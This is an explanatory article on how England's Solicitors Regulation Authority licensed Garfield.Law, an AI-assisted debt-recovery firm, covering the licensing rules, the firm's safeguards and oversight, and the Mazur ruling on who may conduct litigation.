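# How regulators licensed the first AI law firm, and whether the same approval can work for more autonomous AI

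## What does a business need in order to be licensed as a law firm?

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that gives businesses an AI-powered assistant for recovering unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA said that Garfield "is not autonomous", although people often call it the first AI-run law firm. The SRA has no special licence for AI firms, so Garfield applied for the ordinary authorisation that any new law firm needs. The SRA said that, before approving the firm, it had satisfied itself that its rules "can be met by an AI service". Those rules predate the technology and rest on a 2007 Act of Parliament.

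### People, businesses and products

A regulator can license the person who provides a service, the business that sells it, or the product that delivers it.

Each solicitor holds a personal practising certificate and has to renew it by the end of October every year (SRA, 2026). A law firm's authorisation belongs to the company or partnership as a whole and depends on who owns it, who runs it and how it is insured. This is usually called entity regulation. Product approval applies to a tool. For example, if a company makes software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, a medical regulator examines that software and clears it for that use, whichever hospital later buys it.

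A single service can need several of these licences. A hospital, for example, may need its own licence in addition to those for its doctors and scanners. But the regulator looks at different evidence for each kind. Exam results and a clean record are good evidence about a person, but they are almost no help in assessing software. In legal services, the SRA licenses people and businesses and lets them choose their tools.

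### Which legal work needs a licence

Most legal work in England and Wales needs no licence at all. The Legal Services Act 2007 picks out six "reserved legal activities", which only an authorised or exempt person may carry on ("person" here includes a company). The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* sets them out; the Board, or LSB, oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators. In plain terms they are:

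- exercising a right of audience, which means addressing a court and questioning witnesses
- the conduct of litigation, which covers issuing court proceedings, pursuing or defending them, and certain formal steps along the way
- reserved instrument activities, mostly the preparation of documents that transfer or mortgage land, though the *Legal Services Act 2007* also includes documents relating to court proceedings
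- probate activities, meaning the preparation of papers to obtain or oppose legal authority over a dead person's estate
- notarial activities, the traditional work of notaries
- the administration of oaths

It is a crime to do this work without being entitled to. The official Explanatory Notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007* give the maximum sentence as two years in prison, and unlicensed advocacy or litigation is also contempt of court. The exemptions cover, among others, people who represent themselves and people who prepare probate papers without payment. A business that does reserved work through its staff generally needs its own authorisation. According to the Notes, the employee must be entitled as well, but the Legal Services Board records that in March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed unauthorised staff to conduct litigation under the supervision of an authorised person.

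The list does not include legal advice, will-writing or employment advice. Anybody may provide these services, whatever their qualifications, according to a paper that the Legal Services Board hosts. So a company with no lawyers could put a chatbot online that told tenants whether their eviction notices were valid, and charge for it, without applying to the SRA. It would need authorisation only if it did reserved work, such as issuing a court claim on a tenant's behalf. Pretending to be entitled to do reserved work is a separate offence.

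The line falls there mostly for historical reasons. The legal scholar Stephen Mayson found the origins of the six activities "remarkably obscure", according to Legal Futures' *LSB "unwise" to change reserved activities without proper criteria, warns Mayson*. The monopoly on conveyancing (the legal work of transferring property) dates from 1804, when Pitt the Younger wanted to placate an unhappy profession. Violet and McCrone (2023) reported in *Mapping unregulated legal services*, a staff paper for the LSB, that nobody knows why the conduct of litigation was originally restricted.

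That restriction has a decent modern justification. Violet and McCrone cite the Competition and Markets Authority, which argued that bad litigation work can do a client severe and perhaps irreparable harm. The authority was much less convinced by the restriction on probate, where preparing the papers is reserved but handling the dead person's money, which is riskier, is not. Even so, the paper advised against a large-scale review of the list of reserved activities unless it formed part of a wider reform of the legislation.

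AI has made the LSB less comfortable with that position. In a March 2026 speech, its new chief executive, Richard Orpin, said AI was blurring the line between regulated and unregulated advice. Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief* quotes him as calling the existing frameworks largely "built for an analogue world". Orpin said the case for reviewing the reserved activities was growing and that the LSB meant to make it, but he did not announce a review.

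In the meantime, the line affects how well customers are protected. A client of a regulated firm gets professional oversight and an established complaints process, while someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may get neither, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, published in June 2026. The research behind it found almost no standards written specifically for consumer AI legal tools, and 58% of the more general standards are unenforceable guidance. An AI business has some say in whether the SRA regulates it, because it can skip the process by staying out of the six activities but has to apply if it wants to take clients' cases to court.

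### What the SRA requires of a firm

Under the SRA's Authorisation of Firms Rules, an applicant must first fit one of three legal forms. A recognised sole practice is a solicitor in business alone. A recognised body is a firm whose managers and owners are all legally qualified. A licensed body can have owners or managers who are not lawyers, but at least one manager must be an authorised person. This last form, widely known as an alternative business structure, is the natural choice for a technology company with outside investors.

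The firm also needs a practising address. The SRA's *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology* requires one even for firms that work entirely online. The address must be a real place where the firm's regulated work happens, but it can be a director's home.

Most of the other requirements concern people. The SRA must approve the firm's managers and owners as "fit and proper", a test of character and suitability. It treats solicitors as having already passed if they have a current practising certificate and no investigation or adverse finding against them. Other managers and owners need individual approval, and in a licensed body these can include investors. Armstrong Watson (2026), an accountancy firm that advises new practices, puts the usual threshold at a stake of more than 10%. The SRA may also consider anyone who seems likely to influence the people named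 on the form.

Every firm also needs a lawyer with at least three years in practice to supervise its work. The supervisor can be a manager, an employee or someone brought in from outside. Under a further rule, surely written with human staff in mind, a firm may carry on a reserved activity only through a person who is entitled to do so.

Two more named people answer for compliance. The compliance officer for legal practice (COLP) must be authorised to do reserved work and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm and everyone in it follow the SRA's rules and the terms of the authorisation. The compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA) is responsible for compliance in financial matters. The COLP probably matters more for an AI firm, because the SRA states in its compliance tips that it expects at least the COLP to be responsible for regulatory compliance when a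 firm introduces new technology.

At present one person can hold both posts and control the firm too. In a small firm this is easy to arrange. If turnover is no more than £600,000, the SRA deems a lawyer who manages the firm fit to be its compliance officer, so long as that lawyer has a clean record and does not hold the role elsewhere. In December 2025 the SRA began consulting on a plan to change this. Armstrong, in *Strengthening effective oversight*, gave the reason: if the person who controls the firm's decisions is also the person who checks them, serious breaches may go undetected and unreported. (Aileen Armstrong is the SRA's executive director for strategy and policy.)

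The new rules, which the LSB approved, would bar anyone who can make major management decisions alone from serving as COLP or COFA in a firm with turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money. The SRA's draft included a partial exception that would let a sole owner-manager remain COLP, but not COFA, if the firm exceeded only the client-money threshold.

These changes are not in force. Small firms protested that the rules would put some of them out of business, and on 30 September Rose (2026) reported in *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes* that the SRA had suspended the plan. Three weeks later, the SRA confirmed that the changes would not start in January 2027 as intended (Rose, 2026, *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform*). It is now testing alternatives and has set no new date. A suitably qualified founder of an AI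 law firm can therefore still be the person who certifies that the firm's AI complies with the rules.

### Insurance and other protections for clients

A firm cannot practise without professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients who lose money through the firm's mistakes. The SRA's Indemnity Insurance Rules set the minimum cover at £3 million per claim for most firms with limited liability and £2 million for others, with defence costs on top. The policy cannot cap the total the insurer pays across all claims. The insurer also cannot refuse a claim because the firm lied on its application. If the firm closes, cover continues for another six years.

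Some of these terms matter more for a software business than for an ordinary practice. Technology companies routinely disclaim liability in their terms of service, but a law firm may not exclude its liability to clients below the insured minimum. However, the policy may treat all claims arising from "similar acts or omissions, in a series of related matters or transactions" as one claim. A solicitor who misreads a deadline damages one case or a few, while software with the same fault could repeat the error in thousands. If those cases counted as related, all the clients would share one limit of £2 million or £3 million. It is open to argument whether debt claims by unconnected businesses would count as related.

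The insurance requirement also gives insurers something close to a veto, because a firm that cannot find cover has to stop practising. Armstrong Watson advises founders to write their business plan for insurers as well as for the SRA. It says the plan should cover services, management team, premises and IT, financial forecasts, funding and, above all, compliance.

Clients have other protections. The insurance must cover compensation that the Legal Ombudsman, who handles complaints about lawyers, orders a firm to pay. Firms also contribute to a Compensation Fund, which can reimburse people whose money a solicitor has stolen or failed to account for. Firms that hold client money will have to file an accountant's report every year, according to New Law Journal's *SRA toughens up checks on firms* (2026). Applying is still inexpensive. The SRA's *Apply for authorisation of a new firm* lists a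 fee of £2,000 plus £150 for each person who needs individual approval. In the year to October 2026, a new firm's first payment into the Compensation Fund was between £487 and £1,950, with firms that joined later in the year paying less.

### Refusing, restricting and closing a firm

Under the Authorisation of Firms Rules, the SRA will refuse an application unless the applicant convinces it that the firm's managers, owners and governance arrangements are suitable for a legal business and that the firm will comply with SRA rules.

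The SRA can also authorise a firm subject to licence conditions, which are formal restrictions that it can impose at the start or at any later time. These are separate from any safeguards the firm chooses to build into its own product. The SRA can impose a condition if, for example, a firm is likely to put clients at risk or needs monitoring. The condition may require the firm to do something, restrict what work it takes on, or forbid a particular step without the SRA's approval. In principle, the SRA could confine an AI firm to one type of claim, or stop it from replacing its underlying AI model until the SRA agreed.

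The SRA can suspend or revoke a firm's authorisation for breaking the rules, withholding information, insolvency or any other reason it considers in the public interest. It normally has to give the firm 28 days' notice and invite it to respond. It can separately withdraw its approval of an individual manager, owner or compliance officer. In an emergency, the SRA can intervene, which means it takes control of the firm's files and client money and shuts the practice down.

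It used that power against PM Law Group in February 2026, then commissioned the law firm Jenner & Block to review how it had handled the events beforehand. The SRA's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, responded to the findings by saying that the SRA had to move away from a "reactive, enforcement-led model". This matters for AI firms too, because authorisation is a judgement about a business at one moment, and clients' safety afterwards depends a good deal on whether the regulator notices changes.

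### Where software fits in

The SRA's board made the Authorisation of Firms Rules in May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. The rules deal with people, governance and money, and none of them was written with software in mind. They set no accuracy standard, require no testing before launch, and don't specifically require a firm to tell the SRA when it swaps one AI model for another.

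The licensing rules cover software indirectly, through a firm's general duty to have effective systems and controls. Under the SRA's compliance tips, firms may use any technology they think appropriate, subject to the SRA's principles, and should assess the risks, train their staff and monitor the results. The SRA therefore has reason to ask an applicant hard questions about its AI, but it has no fixed standard for judging the answers. It has also had to deal with AI problems in ordinary firms. In its September 2026 update, it announced a warning notice after a number of cases involving inaccurate information and breaches of client confidentiality.

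How much this gap matters depends on the kind of software. A deterministic system applies fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, so a lawyer can check the rules once and know what the system will do. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, generates text by predicting likely continuations. LawFairy (2026), a rule-based firm that the SRA has also authorised and that has an obvious interest in the comparison, objects that LLM tools can vary in their answers and may not explain their reasoning. LLMs also produce hallucinations, which are falsehoods presented as fact, such as a court case that never happened.

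An AI agent can answer questions, but it can also plan and take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it might draft a claim, file it, read the defence and start on a reply. The Authorisation of Firms Rules do not distinguish between agents and other software, so a firm that hands whole cases to an agent must meet the same requirements for a supervising lawyer and compliance officers as one that fills in forms from a fixed set of rules.

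## What was authorised in May 2025, and what did the regulator check?

Philip Young, a solicitor, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded Garfield.Law. Young qualified in 1999, co-founded the London disputes firm Cooke, Young & Keidan and decided in 2022 to retire from it, according to the Law Society Gazette. Long was working on a PhD in quantum physics when Young found him. The idea came from Young's brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber whose customers sometimes didn't pay because they knew he was unlikely to sue. After OpenAI released GPT-4, then its leading LLM, in March 2023, Young thought software could chase unpaid bills like these.

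The small claims court handles debts of up to £10,000. It is meant to be simple enough to use without a lawyer, but many small businesses find it intimidating. Hiring a lawyer rarely makes sense either, because the loser does not have to pay the winner's legal costs, as in most other English litigation, and a solicitor's bill can be as large as the debt. Young said in the American Arbitration Association's *Episode 31*, a podcast interview with both founders, that between £6 billion and £23 billion of small debts go uncollected each year. Elsewhere he has put the top of the range at £50 billion, including slow payments, so the estimate is very rough.

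The application took eight months, and Young called the process "very exhaustive" in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA granted the licence on 14 March 2025, according to its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, but didn't announce it until 6 May. Young had hoped for six months without publicity so that some early claims could get well into the court process, but the Financial Times got the story. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the newspaper had somehow found out, while the Law Society Gazette suspected the SRA of giving it the story.

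The firm's description of itself as "the world's first pure AI law firm", reported by Simpson in *SRA approves 'AI-driven' law firm*, is a bit misleading. Young has since said that the "AI company" label does the product a slight disservice, because much of it is conventional software. The firm also has a human team, which Legal Futures put at about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister, although the Law Society Gazette described a start-up with five employees.

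### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a plumber fits a boiler for a small building company, which never pays the £2,400 bill. The plumber uploads the invoice to Garfield, or imports it from an accounting program, and adds the contract if there is one. The system extracts the details and shows the plumber how it has interpreted them. For example, it might have labelled a company number on the invoice as the plumber's own. The plumber can correct any mistakes.

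Garfield then checks whether this is a valid small debt claim. The sum must be within the £10,000 limit, and the limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing a claim, must not have run out. That period is normally six years, or 12 if the contract is a deed. Garfield also works out the interest the plumber could claim. Because the debtor is a company, Garfield looks up its status and latest accounts at Companies House, the official register of companies. It then gives a view on whether the debtor is solvent, since there is little point in suing a company that has no money.

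If the claim passes, the plumber chooses between a "polite chaser" for £2 and a letter before action for £7.50, plus VAT. A letter before action is the formal warning that comes before a court claim. The plumber reviews the draft, and Garfield sends it to the building company by email or post. The letter identifies Garfield as an AI service. If the company replies that the boiler leaks, Garfield asks the plumber for the information it needs to assess that complaint, then drafts a response.

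If the letters fail, Garfield drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out the facts and the amount owed. The plumber approves the documents and pays, and the system files them through a direct data link with the county court. Young said in a podcast from Garfield AI, the firm's trading name, that where possible the firm charges no more for each stage than the court lets a winner recover for it. A successful claimant should therefore get most of the fees back if the debtor can pay. The firm takes no percentage of the debt.

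What follows depends on the building company:

- If it pays, the case is over.
- If it ignores the claim, Garfield applies for default judgment, which is a win without a hearing.
- If it admits the debt but asks for more time, Garfield helps the plumber respond.
- If it defends the claim, perhaps with a counterclaim for water damage, Garfield drafts a reply and helps the plumber to prepare for a compulsory mediation by telephone.

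If mediation fails too, Garfield compiles the trial bundle (the documents for the hearing) and writes a short skeleton argument (an outline of the plumber's case). The hearing usually lasts about an hour, and the software takes no part in it. The plumber can speak in person or have a barrister do it, as happened in a Garfield case that the Law Society Gazette later reported as a win.

The client approves every step before it happens. The solicitor's role is less clear. At launch, Young told the Law Society Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs. Almost a year later, he described a narrower check to Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, in which a lawyer reviews documents that LLMs have helped to create before they are sent. A document that the rule-based software produces alone may therefore need only the client's approval, though Young did not say so.

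The SRA said Garfield "is not autonomous" because it "will only take a step where the client has approved it", and mentioned supervision as a further safeguard. So the person who must approve each step is the plumber, who probably has no legal training.

### Fixed rules in charge of a language model

Young describes Garfield as a hybrid of an expert system and LLMs. The expert system is deterministic software that encodes a specialist's knowledge as fixed rules, and it controls what the LLMs can do at each point in a claim. The LLMs read the client's documents and messages and help to draft the replies.

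Long told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield checks a claim's validity by first converting the documents into structured data, such as a date and an amount. Ordinary code then tests that data against the legal limits, rather than an LLM judging whether the claim looks valid. A debt of £10,400 always fails the test, however persuasively the client describes it. When the client writes something new, several LLMs run in parallel to work out which parts of the claim need to change, and the system shows the client those changes too.

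Small debt claims suit this design unusually well because they tend to depend on facts and procedure, and the court prescribes the steps. Long calls each stage a "closed problem space", although he also said the first diagram Young gave him had a bewildering number of boxes. Someone has to map every path through a rule-based system in advance, which is feasible for an unpaid invoice but would be much harder for a bitter dispute between business partners.

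The design has a weak point where the language model's output is passed to the rule-based checks. If the model misreads a payment date of March 2018 as March 2021, the limitation check can't detect the error, so it will apply the rule correctly to the wrong date and approve a claim that is years too late. Garfield's main defence is to show the client what it has extracted. This should work fairly well for dates and amounts, because the client knows them and has the invoice to hand.

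The team also tests heavily. Long said that testing took most of their time and building the product took perhaps 30–40%. Some tests are conventional, with known inputs and expected outputs. In others, an LLM simulates a user with or without a small debt to collect, and the team checks whether Garfield classifies the case correctly. This lets them try many branches of the process at once. Simulated users probably provide more complete evidence than real clients, who may photograph half an invoice or leave out the email in which the customer complained.

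### What the SRA examined

The SRA has published only a short account of its checks. It said it had talked to the owners about the firm's processes and "sought reassurance" on several points. It did not say that its staff had put test claims through the software or measured how often the software made mistakes. Young told Legal Futures that the regulator looked at "the product, the people involved and the risks". He told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA had begun by looking very closely at the founders, as one would expect given that the licensing rules are mostly about people.

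The SRA asked first about processes for checking the quality of the work. A bad document can lose a good claim, or start one that should never have reached a court. The SRA's rules set no accuracy standard, but by Young's account the regulator told him that performing at the level of a "reasonably competent human" would be more than good enough. That test is sensible in principle, but it doesn't specify which human. A debt recovery solicitor would set a much higher bar than a plumber filling in the forms after work. Applying the test properly would require comparing the AI with the chosen human on the same set of claims, and the SRA has published no such comparison.

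The SRA said it had also asked for reassurance about Garfield's processes for keeping client information confidential, but it did not describe them or say what terms Garfield had agreed with the suppliers of its LLMs. Clients upload contracts, prices and details of their customers, which a careless software company might store insecurely, show to the wrong user or let a supplier use to train models. Law firms use Garfield to pursue debts owed to their own clients, so a leak could affect people who have never heard of it.

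The SRA also asked about conflicts of interest. Garfield is a "claimant-only firm", according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025), which rules out the most obvious conflict, acting for both sides in a dispute. But businesses that chase debts often owe money too. The building company that owes the plumber £2,400 might be using Garfield to pursue a property developer, in which case Garfield would hold confidential information about the finances of a company it was helping the plumber to sue. A conventional firm searches its client list for such conflicts, and an automated one needs a reliable way to do the same.

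Supervision addresses a different risk, that errors will pile up before anyone notices them. The SRA said that Garfield had supervision and monitoring processes, with closer oversight in the launch phase to catch problems early. Most of this seems to have rested on Young. The SRA register lists him as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, the licensed-body versions of the COLP and COFA roles. He is also the chief executive, and Long says that a lot of the early code is still his. He is therefore well placed to understand what the system is doing, but he is also to some extent checking his own work, an arrangement that the SRA later proposed to end in larger firms.

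The SRA mentioned only the minimum insurance that every law firm must hold, which covers the risk that a client has a good claim but the firm can't afford to pay. It did not say that it had asked for higher cover because of the AI.

Young thinks it also counted in Garfield's favour that many small businesses would otherwise go to court alone or ask a general chatbot for help. The SRA, the government and senior judges were already worried about chatbots. Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, made a similar argument in public, saying that with so many people struggling to get legal help "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge". A regulated product with some errors may well be better than those alternatives, but this comparison doesn't show how many errors it makes.

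### What the case-law bar prevents

The SRA said more about hallucination than about any other risk. It announced that Garfield "will not be able to propose relevant case law" because this is a high-risk area for LLMs. Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly cited AI-invented cases in court. A lawyer who does this may mislead the judge and, if the conduct is serious, face contempt proceedings. The opponent also wastes time looking for a judgment that doesn't exist.

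Barring the system from offering case law prevents it from offering fake cases, and the client loses little because small debt claims seldom depend on precedent. The SRA has not explained how the block works, or what Garfield does when the other side's defence cites a case and the client needs to know whether it matters.

The system could still make many other errors. It could name the wrong company as the debtor, especially if two have similar names. It could also misstate a rule or a deadline without citing any case, or miss a defence.

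In the boiler example, the building company might write that it reported a leak in May and paid another plumber £900 to fix it. If that is true, the company may have an argument for paying £900 less. An LLM might treat the message as a general complaint and draft a firm reply about the unpaid invoice. Every sentence in the reply could be accurate, and the plumber, who is annoyed and believes the boiler was fine, might approve it. Months later, a judge could take £900 off the claim, and the plumber would have missed the chance to settle.

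The problem with that letter is an omission, which a search for invented facts would miss and a reader can spot only by knowing what should have been there. Client approval is therefore a decent safeguard against a wrong date but a poor one against a missed legal point, for which the lawyer's check matters much more. Neither check does much for a debtor whose creditor is mistaken or lying about the facts. That debtor has to rely on the chance to reply and, in the end, on the judge.

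### Licence conditions or product features?

Several commentators have described the case-law bar and client approval as conditions of Garfield's licence. The Law Society Gazette wrote that the regulator had "made several conditions", and Garthwaite's *What the first AI law firm tells other practices about compliance* says the authorisation "came with specific conditions". The SRA's announcement does not use that word. It describes what the system can and can't do in the same tone as it describes the firm's other safeguards.

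The SRA's public register supports the plainer reading. As of June 2026, Garfield's entry had three terms, none of which mentions AI, case law, client approval or small claims. The first applies the "general conditions" in Rule 8 of an older SRA rulebook. The second binds the firm to any obligations that the law or the licensing rules impose. The third allows it to do some financial services work that arises from its legal work.

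These terms appear to be standard. The terms in the SRA register entry for another licensed body, Garrick Law, begin with the same words. In the SRA's older rulebook, Rule 8 contained the general conditions that applied to every authorisation, while Rule 9 covered "further conditions" for a particular firm. Garfield's entry cites only Rule 8.

The SRA can write conditions for individual firms. It earlier licensed the accountants PwC and the insurer Direct Line, and gave them waivers from a rule about running separate unregulated businesses. Legal Futures' *SRA imposes conditions on PwC and Direct Line's ABS licences* describes the conditions. PwC had to keep separate files when it worked jointly with its law firm, and tell clients who regulated which part of the work. Direct Line's law firm needed branding that customers could tell apart from the insurer's. The SRA could just as easily have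 written a condition that Garfield must not propose case law.

So the case-law bar and client approval are best understood as product features that the SRA relied on when it granted an ordinary licence. The £10,000 limit is similar, since it comes from the court's rules and from Garfield's own code, which rejects other kinds of claim. The licence is far broader and covers five of the six reserved activities, all except notarial work. In principle, Garfield could take on probate or the transfer of land if it had suitably qualified people.

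Nothing on the register requires the SRA's consent for the product changes Young has described. He told Legal Futures that small housing disrepair claims might come next, and that Garfield could in time have a role in larger cases. After the launch he also said that the system would soon send automated text messages and make automated phone calls, with controls to stop them becoming a nuisance. The register also does not require consent for letting the system cite cases, or for asking a client to approve a whole claim at the outset instead of each step.

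The SRA could still respond, because Garfield's general duties to clients and the court would continue to apply and the SRA can add a condition at any time. Under the Authorisation of Firms Rules, it can also revoke a licence granted on the basis of misleading or inaccurate information, so what a firm says in its application carries some weight. But that power would not cover a firm that applied honestly and changed its plans a year later. In practice the SRA depends on hearing about changes, and Garfield seems to be unusually forthcoming. Young said that the firm meets the SRA every quarter, and Long mentioned giving it reports on how users move through the system.

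Leaving such details out of the licence can make sense, because software changes constantly and a condition written around a 2025 model could soon become useless or hinder a safer design. But it also means that clients and debtors can't look up which safeguards Garfield must keep, or find out whether it still has them.

The SRA has not published Garfield's application, any test results, the error rate it would accept or its reasons for being satisfied on each point. It may have private assurances from the firm that are stricter than anything on the register. Outsiders have no statutory right to see them, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the SRA. However, the SRA has its own transparency code, under which it aims to release information unless there is a good reason not to.

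### From every document to a sample

Young told Legal Futures that the launch would be staggered and that he was following live claims through the system, "watching all the documents" to make sure they were good. Once he was confident, he would move to "risk-based sampling", which means reading a selection of the output and checking more where a mistake is more likely or would do more damage. For instance, Garfield might have a solicitor read every reply to a counterclaim but only a few of the £2 reminders. The firm has real-time analytics to help it decide what to check, and Young said it could track the quality of its results mathematically.

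He never expected the full check to last, and the Law Society Gazette noted that it would not be viable if the service became popular. The firm probably loses money when a solicitor spends ten minutes on a letter that sells for £7.50.

The SRA said in its announcement that oversight would be heavier at the start, but it has not said what would justify reducing it. It has given no accuracy target or minimum number of completed claims, and it has not said whether the firm needs the SRA's agreement before moving to sampling. Because the register lists no condition, that decision appears to be Young's, although the SRA could object at the quarterly meetings.

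The change seems to have come more slowly than Young hoped. When Thomas interviewed him for an article published in April 2026, a lawyer was still checking the documents LLMs had helped to create. Young was growing impatient. He said lawyers rarely needed to adjust Garfield's work, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

He could be right, because a tired reviewer can introduce a mistake into a correct draft. But a low correction rate is weak evidence on its own. The drafts may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully because the drafts usually looked fine. Garfield could find out which by adding deliberate errors to some drafts, or by having a second lawyer review a batch without seeing the first lawyer's verdict. Young gave no figures for the corrections and did not mention any such test.

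### How lawyers and judges responded

Young had expected a lukewarm welcome from the profession at best, but found that law firms made up a sizable share of his early users. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, called the authorisation "a significant milestone", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). He also said that the necessary safeguards had to be in place and that solicitors remain accountable to their clients whatever technology they use. The Law Society of England and Wales has made this last point about AI systems in general too, as Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* reported.

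In an article for the Law Society of Scotland, the legal academic Corsino San Miguel praised Garfield as a responsible and disciplined example of AI in law. San Miguel was less sure about its effect on the profession, and asked how new lawyers would learn the job if software took over their early tasks.

The best-known judicial praise came from Lord Justice Birss, the deputy head of civil justice. He said that technology of the kind Garfield had demonstrated was "absolutely at the core of what we can do for access to justice". He was speaking at a Civil Justice Council forum in 2024, while the SRA was still considering the application, so he was not assessing the licensed service. Young says that senior judges have cautiously welcomed Garfield but, as judges, can't endorse a private product.

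Other judges have spoken more cautiously about legal AI in general. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, is enthusiastic about digital justice. But in *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) compared AI to a chainsaw, which is very useful in the right hands and extremely dangerous in the wrong ones.

In *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, warned that the courts would face a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people who use AI to write their own court papers (Briggs, 2026). An AI system can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it and respond, and Briggs doubted that taxpayers would pay for many more staff and judges. He thought the courts would probably have to use AI as well.

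Briggs was talking mainly about cheap general-purpose chatbots. Young would presumably answer that Garfield makes judges' lives easier by giving them properly prepared claims instead of the muddled ones people often write themselves. Both points could be true. A well-drafted claim takes less of a judge's time than a bad one, but Garfield's purpose is to make it worth pursuing debts that businesses used to write off, and each of those extra claims adds to judges' work.

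## Who is responsible when software does the legal work?

When the SRA authorised Garfield, it said that named solicitors would be responsible for everything the system produced "and for anything that goes wrong". At Garfield that mainly means Philip Young, who holds both compliance posts. But the consequences differ depending on whether a lawyer is responsible to a regulator, a client or a judge, and some of the responsibility falls on the firm rather than on individual solicitors.

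### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose Garfield drafts a claim for the plumber whose customer refuses to pay £2,400 because the boiler leaked. The claim ignores the leak, but the plumber approves it and Young's check misses the problem. At the hearing, the judge takes £900 off the debt and is annoyed that nobody dealt with the leak earlier.

The SRA handles professional discipline and would ask whether Young or the firm had broken its rules. Solicitors remain accountable for work that others do under their supervision, and a firm's managers are jointly responsible for its compliance. Serious cases go to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can fine solicitors or strike them off, but disciplinary action would not compensate the plumber.

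To get compensation, the plumber would have to claim against Garfield.Law Ltd, the company the plumber hired, and show that its work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and caused a loss. The loss might be small here. If the building company was always entitled to its £900, the plumber has lost only some fees and the chance to settle sooner. But a single missed deadline, which the SRA might not think worth pursuing, could cost a client the whole debt they were owed.

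The firm's compulsory insurance should pay the plumber even if the firm is nearly broke, but it can't protect Young from action by the SRA.

Duties to the court are unusual because the client can't waive them. A solicitor must not mislead the judge, advance points that are not properly arguable or waste the court's time, even if the client wants this. Judges can enforce these duties themselves by making a lawyer pay the costs that bad conduct has caused, reporting the lawyer to a regulator and, in the worst cases, treating the conduct as contempt.

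The named solicitor matters most for discipline and duties to the court, but the firm's licence and insurance matter more to a client who mainly wants compensation.

### Can a solicitor answer for work that someone else does?

The SRA's approach assumes that a solicitor can be responsible for work they did not personally do. For six months from September 2025, it was doubtful whether the law allowed this for court claims.

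The case that raised the doubt was about an unpaid bill, like Garfield's cases. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys was owed about £50,000 in legal fees, according to Chambers and Partners' *A sigh of relief*, and the person running the claim had no practising certificate. The debtors, Julia Mazur and a Mr Stuart, objected.

On 16 September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in the High Court that an unauthorised person may not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision, and may only support a solicitor who is conducting it (Foot Anstey, *The Mazur judgment*). The judge took this distinction from submissions by the Law Society and the SRA. Conducting litigation without being entitled to is a crime, so firms with many paralegals and legal executives quickly had to work out which tasks went beyond support.

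The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), many of whose members do this work, first heard of the ruling when the judge handed it down. In *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026), its lawyers describe the appeal that followed. The Law Society at first argued that an authorised person had to approve every reserved step in advance. It later withdrew that argument and sided with the SRA, which accepted that staff could take some steps without prior approval if they followed strict protocols.

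CILEX's lawyers used that concession. They argued that if a paralegal may issue a claim that no solicitor has yet approved, this can only be lawful because the solicitor is responsible for the claim anyway. The law therefore does not need to distinguish between supporting litigation and conducting it, they said.

The Court of Appeal agreed on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who in 2024 had praised the kind of technology that Garfield demonstrated, gave the judgment. It depended on the meaning of the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". According to the official summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling them and being responsible for them. A solicitor who directs a case and takes responsibility for it therefore carries it on, even if a paralegal fills in and files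 every form. Solicitors had delegated in this way since Victorian times, and the court found that the 2007 Act was not meant to stop them.

The court required the solicitor to properly manage, supervise and control the work, not just sign for the result, and left the details to the regulators. Some work will need a solicitor's approval in advance. For routine work, it may be enough to hold regular meetings and check a sample. gunnercooke's *What the Court of Appeal’s Mazur Decision Means for Litigation Practitioners* gives straightforward debt recovery, the kind of work Garfield does, as an example of routine work.

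The court also kept the criminal offence alive. LexisNexis (2026) draws attention to a warning from Lady Justice Andrews, who sat on the appeal, that an unauthorised person still commits an offence by running a case other than for and on behalf of an authorised one. The decision is now settled law, since Coupland (2026), in *Mazur*, confirmed that nobody would appeal further. (Jennifer Coupland is CILEX's chief executive.)

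### Is the software a "person"?

While the High Court's ruling still stood, Young wrote that Garfield's software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so cannot conduct litigation. His second point was that a solicitor checks each document before it goes out. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports both points.

Young is right that software is not a person. The SRA has since said that AI has no separate legal personality, and a court can't send a program to prison. But someone has still issued a claim against the building company, and the Act requires whoever conducts the litigation to be authorised or exempt. Garfield meets this requirement because the firm has a licence and Young is a solicitor. An unlicensed start-up running the same software for customers could hardly argue that no person is conducting the litigation,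 because the start-up is a company and the Act treats companies as persons.

Young complained that the original ruling might stop a legal executive who had run hundreds of cases from filing a document that a newly qualified solicitor could file. Yet on his view, a computer program could prepare and file that document if a solicitor had checked it. Several high-volume law firms noticed this and approached Garfield about using automation to keep their businesses viable. The Court of Appeal has since removed most of software's advantage over legal executives by allowing them to do this work again.

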